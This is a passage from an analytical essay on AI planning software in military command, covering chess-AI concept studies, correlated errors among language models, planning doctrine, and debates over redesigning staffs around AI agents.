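Vicksburg is also a poor example of a plan that nobody could understand. Sherman understood it well enough to explain his objections, and he disagreed about its chances of success. The same is true of Hill and Blair's other main example, Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts could see what the move was, but they thought it was a mistake. Hill and Blair claim only that original strategies are hard to grasp immediately, which leaves open how much a person could understand after study.

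Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested this with chess. AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers compared the lists along the line of play that AlphaZero chose with those along lines it considered worse. They then looked for a set of weights, *v*, mostly zeros, that gave the chosen line at least as high a score at every step:

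v · z<sub>chosen</sub> ≥ v · z<sub>rejected</sub>

They treated each such set of weights as a concept. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. Fewer than 2 percent of the candidates passed both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, which were moves with no explanation in words, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

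| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, pulled the bishop back, and a few moves later gave up its queen for lesser pieces. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square. Chess players learn not to make that trade, but the plan makes sense once someone points out that the pawn's move had exposed the black king. Without that move, White would have been losing.

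The scores suggest that people can learn some original machine ideas from examples alone. They don't show how many, because the researchers had already discarded every concept that the weaker program couldn't learn. The study also had no comparison group, so the players may have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the study a proof of concept. The players did worse afterward on two of the 13 concepts. Even after studying, four of the best players in the world missed more than half the puzzles, so Hill and Blair are right that originality often makes a plan hard to grasp at first. This matters less to a staff preparing a campaign, which may have weeks to study a strange plan, than to an air battle crew, which has minutes.

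Studies of chess programs give mixed evidence on whether their internal concepts match human ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers detected many human chess concepts in the network, although it was trained without human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined another program of grandmaster strength. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. A network could still use unfamiliar internal concepts to produce a plan that people can follow.

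DARPA wants SCEPTER's courses of action to be both novel and "interpretable," which assumes that a plan can be both. It has published no results that show whether this is possible. Its procedure could also hide a failure, because military planners review the few best courses of action and decide whether they are useful, and planners who think as Sherman did would reject a plan like Grant's.

### How much explanation a commander needs

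Hill and Blair compare a machine's explanation to a parent's story about Santa Claus, which satisfies the child but does not describe where the presents came from. They are right that the machine's stated reasons may be invented, and experiments on machine advice give reason to worry that people will believe them. A complete explanation may not help either. An expert at Hill's conference said that a program can prove its plan is the best for the information it has, but the proof is a search tree too large for any person to read.

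A commander rarely needs a complete account of a plan. Amazon's warehouse software has workers put goods on whatever shelf has space, so towels may lie next to ketchup. No worker could remember where everything is, but the reason for this arrangement is easy to understand. The computer tracks the items and works out the quickest route for each order.

For a river crossing, the commander mainly needs a list of what the plan depends on, such as a riverbed that can carry 100 vehicles and enemy guns that stay behind the hills until 01:00. Scouts can check both, even if the program's explanation of how it found the plan is made up. But it is hard to know whether the list is complete, and scouts won't check the enemy's tank reserve if it isn't listed.

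### When planners make the same mistake

The case for consensus depends on the planners making different mistakes. If three planners each err 10 percent of the time, independently, all three err in 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or 0.1 percent, of cases. If half of each planner's errors instead come from a shared cause, such as an outdated map, that cause alone makes all three wrong in 5 percent of cases, 50 times as often. Adding more planners that use the same map can't bring the figure below 5 percent.

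| | Independent errors | Half of errors share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Some right, some wrong | 27.0% | 14.2% |

Planners that share an outdated map disagree less often, so people have fewer cases to review. A staff that judged the system by how smoothly it ran would therefore prefer these planners.

Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. The more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that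 models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

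3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

The three models from three companies therefore provided about as much evidence as one and a half independent judges. Adding weaker models made the group more independent but not more accurate. The majority vote of a panel of 11 stronger and weaker models was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the original three.

Checking models in pairs can also miss the most dangerous case, when all of them fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, more than twice the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise results. Seventeen cases is a small number, and some of the wrong answers may have differed, in which case a consensus check would have caught them.

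Results from a legal test are more encouraging for the disagreement check. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. But at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so if any disagreement had triggered human review, a wrong answer could have gone unreviewed on at most 1.6 percent. This would require a lot of human review, which Hill and Blair want to avoid because it slows decisions down.

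All these tests used questions with known answers, and shared errors could be rarer or more common in military plans. A plan can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so two faulty plans are less likely to match by chance. But planners in one headquarters will usually draw on the same intelligence. Programs that relied on the American targeting database would all have classified the school in Minab as a military site.

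Using different kinds of software would help. A rule-based scheduler and a language model probably share fewer weaknesses than two language models do, though not if both read the same database. A staff could also measure how often its planners fail together and set the required level of agreement accordingly. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes a method for this, based on votes from 28 models, that accounts for whether a wrong approval or a wrong refusal is worse. The method needs past cases with known right answers, and hardly any exist for campaign plans.

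### What it means for two plans to agree

Two firing solutions are easy to compare because each consists of a few numbers. Gunners measure angles in mils, 6,400 to a circle, and an error of one mil moves the shell about a meter sideways for every kilometer of range. If two calculated directions differ by 3 mils at 10 kilometers, the aiming points are about 30 meters apart. Gunners can decide in advance whether that is close enough.

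No such measure exists for plans. Suppose two programs both send a battalion across the ford, but one crosses at 01:00 after a feint at the bridge, and the other crosses at 03:00 without a feint. The outlines of the two plans would match, although the second plan might fail because nothing distracts the defenders. Even two good versions of the same plan would almost never match on all 500 entries in a matrix. Two programs can also disagree without either being wrong, because the ford plan and the pontoon plan might both work.

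The artillery comparison is even weaker for the disagreement check. An observer who adjusts fire measures the distance between the shell and the target, but comparing plans shows only how much they differ from each other. Independent calculation in gunnery has the same limit, because if the observer reports the wrong grid square, both calculations will match and the shells will land in the wrong place. The observer can at least correct the aim after the first round, whereas a brigade that fails in its first attempt at a surprise crossing has lost the element of surprise.

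Consensus also works against the originality that Hill and Blair want to exploit. If each of three programs has a 20 percent chance of finding a plan like Grant's, independently of the others, all three will find it in only 0.8 percent of cases. In another 48 percent, one or two will find it and the rest will propose something else. The disagreement then goes to people who, by Hill and Blair's account, can't understand the plan, so they would still need an explanation.

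A better arrangement would have one program propose a plan and the others estimate its chance of success and likely losses. The staff could then compare numbers again, and an unusual plan would not be rejected just because one program alone had proposed it. The estimates could still share errors, as the judgments did in the tests by Hossain and colleagues.

DARPA's *DISCORD*, the page for a program that opened to proposals in May 2026, describes software that would give commanders a range of very different strategies, rather than a consensus plan, and leave the choice to their judgment. One aim is to make that choice hard for an enemy to predict. An enemy with similar models might well predict a plan that all the models agree on.

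### Whether the commander still commands

Wilcox and Metcalf cite and reject Hill and Blair's argument. They say commanders "lose control of processes that they cannot understand," and ask whether people still matter if they only watch such a process. They also doubt that practice in simulations solves the problem, because a program that starts from bad data will learn the wrong lessons. Some of their evidence, such as the flawed plans in the War College games, concerns language models of 2025, whereas Hill and Blair are writing about future systems that may work differently. But their point about command does not depend on how good the software is.

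Commanders who cannot explain a plan may struggle to adapt it when the situation changes. Suppose a program sends the 2nd Battalion to an empty hill, and nobody knows why. At 02:00 the enemy's tanks appear somewhere unexpected. The battalion commander can't tell whether the hill still matters, and neither can the brigade commander, because there was never an intent to pass on. The staff could use the program to make a new plan, but only if its data are up to date and the radio still works.

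Hill and Blair can answer that armies already rely on people who carry out plans they don't believe in. Sherman expected Grant's march to fail, but did his part because he knew and trusted Grant. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every officer must be convinced before acting, but a weaker one to Wilcox and Metcalf, because Grant understood the plan. He could answer Sherman's questions, change course when something went wrong and take responsibility for the result. If a program devises the plan and no one understands it, nobody is in Grant's position.

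Sherman's trust in Grant also rested on experience, and Hill and Blair want trust in machines to rest on results too. But a program would have to succeed 29 times in a row before a commander could be 95 percent confident that it fails less than 10 percent of the time. An army can collect 29 results for short air-defense problems in a week of exercises, but no army fights 29 comparable campaigns.

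Their other answer is that refusing a plan can also cost lives. Suppose a conventional plan would cost 300 casualties. A strange one would cost 100 if it works and 1,500 if it fails. The strange plan is better on average if its chance of working is above

(1,500 − 300) ÷ (1,500 − 100) ≈ 86 percent

If three planners are each right 90 percent of the time and half of their errors share a cause, a plan they all agree on has about a 94 percent chance of working. This holds even if planners that are wrong always agree with one another. A commander who used the conventional plan instead, because it could be understood, would suffer about 120 more casualties on average. But the planners may be much less reliable when a plan is unlike anything in their data. If each is right only 60 percent of the time, the same calculation gives an agreed plan about a 61 percent chance of working, barely better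 than a single planner's. Following it would then lead to about 640 casualties on average, more than twice as many as the conventional plan.

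## Which rules of planning doctrine rest on human limits

Hill and Blair would no longer expect commanders to understand a plan before ordering it. Other parts of doctrine may be open to the same challenge. *Beyond Linear Planning*, an article published by the Marine Corps University, argues that AI agents could "redefine the foundational principles" of military planning. Some of those principles exist because staffs calculate slowly, and software can make them less necessary. Others exist because enemies are unpredictable and reports arrive late, which faster software does not change.

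Six rules from US doctrine and practice are to keep plans simple, to state the commander's intent, to compare about three courses of action, to leave subordinates two-thirds of the available time, to put only a few units under one headquarters, and to let subordinates choose how to carry out their tasks. How much each rule matters depends on who plans and who acts. Software can plan for soldiers, as CADET did, and people can plan for robots, as in the OFFSET trials. Software can also both plan and act under a human commander, as COA-GPT did in a computer game.

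| Rule | Whose limit it reflects | Software plans, soldiers act | People plan, robots act | Software plans, robots act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple plans | Mainly those who act | Still matters | Matters less | Matters least |
| Stated intent | Anyone facing surprises | Still matters | Someone must turn it into exact limits | Matters most |
| About three COAs | The planner and the commander | Weaker for testing, not for choosing | Still matters | Weaker for testing, not for choosing |
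| Two-thirds of the time | Those who act | Still matters, and is easier to follow | Nearly disappears | The commander needs the time instead |
| Few units per headquarters | The commander | Slightly weaker | Depends on how often robots need help | Depends on how much the commander must approve |
| Free choice of method | The planner, and anyone with poor information | Still matters | Depends on the robots' abilities | Depends on the radio links |

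### Simple plans and stated intent

The U.S. Army's *Planning*, an article on avoiding common staff mistakes, recommends "simple plans, with appropriate details for the essential elements." Simple plans are easier to write, but they help most when soldiers carry them out. A company commander who has been awake for 22 hours has to remember which road to take, when the artillery changes targets and what to do if the bridge blows up. Software that can schedule 500 actions in seconds doesn't help the commander remember them. It may make the problem worse, because having to write plans by hand used to discourage staffs from adding detail.

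Simplicity also protects against chance delays, which affect machines too. Suppose each point where one unit depends on another's timing has an independent 98 percent chance of going right. A plan with 10 such points runs on time in 82 percent of cases (0.98<sup>10</sup>), but one with 40 does so in only 45 percent. Robots that kept each timing 99.5 percent of the time could carry out the 40-point plan with the same 82 percent chance. Robots would therefore allow more complicated plans, unless the enemy could disrupt many of the timings at once with a jammer. If people write the plan, they also still have to work out all 40 points themselves.

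*Planning Effectively*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps' planning doctrine, suggests loosely coupled plans, whose parts depend little on one another, when separate staffs find it hard to coordinate. Software that keeps all the staffs working on one shared plan could remove that difficulty, but it would not help two battalions coordinate if they lost radio contact while crossing a river.

The commander's intent is needed for similar reasons. The U.S. Army gives examples of what can upset a plan: the enemy behaves unexpectedly, a route becomes impassable, or units use supplies at an unexpected rate. Any of these can upset even a plan made by the best possible software. Soldiers who know the purpose can then improvise, but robots need someone to have turned it into exact limits beforehand, as the example of securing the mill showed.

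The limits of human memory explain only why a commander's intent is short. A robot could store the full orders of every headquarters above it, along with a long list of trade-offs, such as how many vehicles to risk to keep a bridge undamaged. But the commander would have to decide each trade-off in advance, and may not know the answers until the situation arises.

If software makes the plan and robots carry it out, the commander contributes little beyond the statement of intent, so careless wording there does more harm. A human staff told to "seize a crossing" would probably ask whether the whole division has to use it. Software might take the instruction literally and have the robots dig in at the ford.

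### Three courses of action

Staffs commonly draft three COAs, as the officers in the CADET trial at Fort Leavenworth had to, mostly because they lack time to test more. If a staff needs two hours to wargame one COA, it needs six hours for three and 20 for ten, which is more than the river brigade has before its deadline. Software can test hundreds overnight, so it largely removes this limit.

The value of extra options depends on how accurate the test is. Suppose the true quality of a staff's COAs varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the staff picks the one that scores highest on the test. The table gives the average quality of the chosen COA, in points above a typical one. In the last column, the test has random errors as large as the real differences between the COAs.

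| COAs tested | Perfect test | Test with large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 30 | 20 | 14 |
| 300 | 29 | 20 |

Having more options helps even when the test used to choose among them is poor, but choosing among 300 options with that test gains only as much as choosing among 30 with a perfect one. The gain could vanish if the test's errors are not random, for example if a simulator leaves out a soft riverbed.

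Wargame results are likely to contain large errors. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, points out that US doctrine has no formal method for estimating combat power. Planners use their own judgment, even though the estimate strongly affects which side wins a wargame. A program that repeats this judgment 300 times gives 300 consistent results that may all be wrong in the same way. Planners will therefore be able to test options quickly before they can trust the results.

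The other limit is the commander's attention, which software doesn't remove. A commander has no more time to read 300 options than the DASH crews had, and so still needs a shortlist of about three. The options on it should differ in ways that call for a decision, such as a quick plan with more casualties and a slow one with fewer. Picking the three highest-scoring COAs might not achieve this, because they could be nearly identical.

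When people plan for robots without such software, the old limit applies in full, because the staff still has to wargame each option itself.

### Two-thirds of the time

Under the one-third/two-thirds rule, a headquarters uses at most a third of the time before an operation for its own planning and leaves the rest to its subordinates, who need it to make their own plans, brief their soldiers and rehearse. In *The Major's Guide to Hurting Soldiers*, Coffman (2018), then a brigadier general, writes that late information "crushes Soldiers, Leaders, and organizations." He thinks the rule mainly suits short-notice planning.

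Each level applies the rule again, so platoons lose the most time when the brigade is slow. If a brigade has 27 hours, it takes 9 and leaves 18. The battalion then takes 6 and the company takes 4, which leaves 8 hours for the platoons. If software cuts the brigade's share to one hour and the lower levels still take a third each, the platoons get about 11.5 hours. The extra time would help platoon leaders, who often have very little. *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* (Perez, 2025) reports that lieutenants may have to plan in one to two hours after a change of orders, though their courses allow them four to eight.

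The brigade might not pass the saved time on. It could spend the eight hours on more simulations, or issue a new plan every hour because software has made planning so easy. Every battalion, company and platoon would still need time to read each new version and change its own arrangements. The U.S. Army's operations manual, *FM 3-0* (2022), tells commanders to balance frequent updates against subordinates' need for "sufficient time and freedom of maneuver."

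Robots don't need to sleep, be persuaded or rehearse, so the rule hardly applies when they carry out the plan. They still need charged batteries and time to reach their positions, and any soldiers working beside them need as much warning as before. If software also makes the plan, most of the remaining time should go to the commander, who has to check it. A headquarters could then have good reason to break the rule and keep 90 percent of the time.

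### How many units, and how much freedom

Armies usually put only a few units directly under one headquarters, like the three battalions of the river brigade. The U.S. Army argues for delegation because no one person can "keep up with the number of decisions" in combat, and the same limit underlies this practice. The work of coordination also grows faster than the number of units. Three battalions form 3 pairs that could get in each other's way, and 12 form 66.

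Software can watch all 66 pairs of 12 battalions for clashes over roads or artillery, so a headquarters might manage a few more battalions than before. But the 12 battalion commanders would also want decisions and reinforcements, and sometimes to argue, and the brigade commander has to know each of them well enough to judge whose report of disaster to believe. The number of robots a commander can control depends mainly on how often they need help. If software also directs the robots, the number depends on how many actions need the commander's approval. If each approval takes a minute, the commander can approve at most 60 actions an hour, however many robots there are.

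Limiting how many units a headquarters directs also limits the harm if that headquarters is destroyed, a benefit that doesn't depend on human attention. A headquarters that directs 12 battalions is a more valuable target than one that directs three, and its loss leaves more units without orders. If an army doubled the span because software could handle it, one missile could leave twice as many units without orders.

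The rule that commanders should leave the method to their subordinates predates AI. The U.S. Army quotes its own 1905 regulation, which told commanders to stress the objective and "leave open the means to be employed." The regulation warned against detailed instructions when orders take a long time to arrive, or when commanders can't foresee the conditions in which subordinates will carry them out. Radios and drones have weakened both reasons, except when the enemy jams them.

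Subordinates also need enough judgment to use their freedom. The U.S. Marine Corps accepts that less experienced commanders may need more detailed plans, which require less judgment. By this reasoning, robots should get detailed orders, since they are poor at working out what their commander would want. Experienced battalion commanders should get as much freedom under a machine's plan as under a plan made by a human staff.

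Planning software makes it easy to take away subordinates' freedom to decide details for themselves. A human staff has no time to tell 40 platoons which side of the road to drive on, but a program can do it in seconds. Its instructions then replace decisions by people who will be able to see the road.

Even when software plans and robots act, headquarters may do better to leave the robots some choices, because a robot gets its own camera picture immediately, while headquarters gets it late, in poor quality or not at all. This reason for delegation rests on the limits of radio links rather than human limits. A commander might let a robot choose its route but not whether to fire into an occupied house, because a robot can't be held responsible.

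### What a staff loses when it receives a finished plan

Many officers also believe that planning is worth more than the plan, as in Eisenhower's remark. This is more a claim about what planning does to the planners than a rule for writing plans. The U.S. Marine Corps' planning manual, *MCDP 5*, calls planning "too complex and situation-dependent to be treated as a routine procedure." The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a paper on planning by divisions, describes a good plan as one that "facilitates effective action in the face of unforeseen events." By that standard, a plan's quality depends partly on what its users know that is not written in it.

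In the river example, the staff rejected the pontoon plan because the brigade has only one floating bridge. If the ford floods at 00:30, officers who took part in that discussion remember the alternative and its weakness, and can have the bridge trucks moving within minutes. A staff that received the finished ford plan from software may not know that anyone considered a pontoon crossing.

While planning, the staff also learns who depends on whom. The Center for Army Lessons Learned describes how staff officers look for information in their own fields and work out how it affects the courses of action. For example, a supply officer might find out that the artillery shells have to use the same road as the 2nd Battalion, and from then on phone the operations officer whenever a truck breaks down. The officer wouldn't form that habit just by reading a matrix that shows both movements.

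Software could preserve some of this by saving each rejected course of action with the reason for rejecting it and listing the assumptions behind the chosen plan. This record would be useful only if the reasons are true, which is uncertain when a language model writes them. The relationships among the officers are harder to replace.

A machine's plan should be compared with the planning that staffs actually do, not with ideal planning. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process* (MDMP), an introduction to an Army handbook, reports "negative MDMP trends" in exercises and finds that staffs do better when they have trained in the process beforehand. An exhausted staff filling in forms may learn little about the problem. If the officers received a machine's plan after ten minutes and spent three hours looking for ways it could fail, they might understand the problem better than if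 they had spent those hours writing their own.

A staff could therefore, at least in principle, leave the drafting to a machine and do the learning separately. They could wargame the machine's plan by hand, with one officer playing the enemy, and have another explain it to the battalions without notes. This would take up much of the time the software saved. If the commander instead cuts planning from eight hours to ten minutes and goes straight to the order, the staff misses that learning.

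How much the learning matters depends on who has to adapt. If robots carry out the plan and software can replace it in seconds, a staff's memory of the pontoon discussion is worth less. That memory becomes valuable again if the software fails, or if someone has to decide whether to trust a strange new plan. An article in The Cipher Brief, an American security news site, welcomes agents because officers' experience limits their creativity, but warns that "reducing planning to a button click" could weaken critical analysis in future generations. Both effects are plausible and could occur in the same staff.

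### The case for redesigning staffs around agents

In their CSIS report *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (2025), Jensen and Strohmeyer propose changing the staff itself. They trace its present form to Napoleon's time and call it too slow for a war in which software agents act in milliseconds. AI now combines intelligence, refines threat assessments and recommends actions, which they say cuts decision times from days to minutes. They compare three designs, Networked, Relational and Adaptive, for smaller staffs that work with agents, and judge Adaptive the most effective and resilient.

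Their complaint about size is convincing. Jensen writes in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) that headquarters have grown as air, space and information added more data and more decisions, and that the result is diminishing returns and a "coordination nightmare". Twenty officers can form 190 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Staffs avoid most of these one-to-one contacts by dividing into sections and holding fixed meetings, but the meetings take time too.

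Big headquarters are also easy to find. A picture published with Jensen's article shows the electronic emissions of a brigade training in California, with the command posts standing out in bright red. Military Strategy Magazine treats the need to disperse command posts for survival as a reason to reorganize, separate from faster decisions. A staff of 20 is easier to hide than a staff of 100, though its AI agents may need data links that the enemy can detect.

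Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that smaller, faster staffs generate better options more quickly than large ones. The experiments with CADET and the DASH tools support the claim about speed far more strongly than the claim about quality. The Pentagon's digital and AI office supported the report, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells planning agents. He knows the tools well, and his employer would profit from a move to smaller staffs that use them.

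Jensen and Strohmeyer would keep officers to manage the agents, verify their recommendations and take over if the networks failed. A small staff is weakest at that last task. Working 12-hour shifts, a staff of 100 provides 1,200 officer-hours a day and a staff of 20 provides 240. If the agents stopped, the smaller staff would have to fall back on simple plans and a few courses of action, and it may not have practiced working that way. Jensen and Strohmeyer say China's strategy is to disrupt American decision networks, so the agents might well fail when the staff is busiest.

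Jensen recognizes the danger in *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (The Conversation, 2025). He calls for stress-testing staffs that use agents under cyber and electronic attack, and for teaching officers how agents work and how to build them. Such tests would be more useful than further comparisons under good conditions. They would be most informative if a large staff without agents faced the same attack, since large staffs also rely on networks.

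### The case for keeping mission command central

The U.S. Army bases mission command on the view that military operations are "inherently human endeavors" in which all sides keep adapting. Neither this view nor the practical case for trusting the officer on the scene requires a large staff. A headquarters of 20 people that uses AI agents to issue a short order by 14:00 and then leaves its battalions to carry it out would practice mission command better than a headquarters of 200 that finishes its order at midnight.

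The conflict arises when headquarters uses the software to direct everything itself. If agents can recommend a move for each company every five minutes, a commander will be tempted to order those moves. Subordinates who get used to this may stop making decisions, and then do badly when the radio fails. Praising initiative in doctrine won't prevent this. It would be more practical for commanders to limit which decisions their agents may send down as orders, and have them send the rest as information.

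An article in National Security Journal makes a broader argument for keeping people at the center. Replying to Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025), *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, it contends that agents may change how wars are fought but not why. The purpose of war is to influence human behavior and political outcomes. That is a good reason for people to choose a war's aims and judge whether an operation serves them, but a much weaker reason for them to calculate fuel deliveries, which serve the same purpose whether a person or a machine does the calculation.

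### Why better prediction may make judgment matter more

Goldfarb and Lindsay, in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war*, expect AI to increase the need for human judgment. They treat AI as a source of predictions. Machines may replace people where a problem is well defined and good data are plentiful, but problems in war are more often ambiguous, with little reliable data. People therefore have to decide which data to collect, what to predict and what to do about the prediction.

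The argument is based on an idea from economics that when the price of one good falls, demand rises for the goods used with it. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* gives the example of a baker whose cheaper bread increases the demand for butter and jam. In the same way, making predictions easier to produce would increase the demand for people who can use them.

Two commanders must each decide whether to shell a village where enemy tanks may be hiding. The first thinks shelling the village when no tanks are there is twice as bad as letting tanks escape, and so needs to be at least 67 percent sure that tanks are there (2 ÷ 3). The second thinks it is ten times as bad and needs to be at least 91 percent sure (10 ÷ 11).

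| Predicted chance that the tanks are there | First commander | Second commander |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| 80% | Shells the village | Holds fire |
| 99% | Shells the village | Shells the village |

When the prediction is poor, the commanders make the same choice whatever their values. At 80 percent, their choice depends on their values, as Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect. But at 99 percent they agree again, so near-perfect prediction would make judgment matter less for this question. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument therefore depends partly on their view that military data will stay poor. People would still need judgment to decide which questions to ask, such as whether the villagers have left.

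Enemies would also deliberately keep the data poor. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever adversary to change any problem that AI becomes good at solving. An enemy who learns that the software finds tanks by their radio signals can leave the radios behind and move the tanks elsewhere. The software's 99 percent record then makes matters worse, because commanders trust it.

People are also needed to keep the software working. Lindsay cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from a panel on the US missile defense program of the 1980s because he thought its software could never be tested realistically. Parnas noted that programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter to fix software, and that truck-mounted computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on the walls around them. If AI agents need similar attention in the field, technicians will have to replace some of the officers that Jensen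 and Strohmeyer remove from the staff.

Language models make prediction and judgment harder to separate, because they produce recommendations and reasons as well as predictions. In the crisis simulations, the models produced decisions on how far to escalate, though no one had given them exact values for lives and territory. Human judgment is still necessary, because if the commander doesn't set those values, the model's training and the wording of the prompt will determine them.

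### Where the disagreement is about facts and where it is about values

Jensen and Strohmeyer agree with Goldfarb and Lindsay that people must stay involved. Much of their disagreement is factual and concerns how often military problems are clear enough, and data good enough, for software to work without constant human correction. Armed forces can study this in exercises where small staffs with AI agents and large staffs without them face the same enemy, who is free to deceive both. They can cut the networks halfway through each exercise, then compare the results and the number of technicians each staff needed.

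Jensen wants officers who can build AI agents, while Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that even junior personnel will need to understand politics and local conditions. Time at staff college is limited, so teaching more of one probably means teaching less of the other. Experience could show which kind of officer catches more of the software's mistakes.

Other disagreements would remain whatever experiments showed. Suppose staffs with agents won 90 of 100 wargames, staffs that planned by hand won 80, and everyone accepted the result. Officers who had doubted only whether the agents worked would change their minds. Others would still want people to make the plan, even if that meant more defeats, because they think soldiers should not risk their lives on orders that no human devised or can defend. Those who prefer the agents would have to accept that, when a plan fails, the commander may be unable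 to tell the soldiers' families why it had seemed right.
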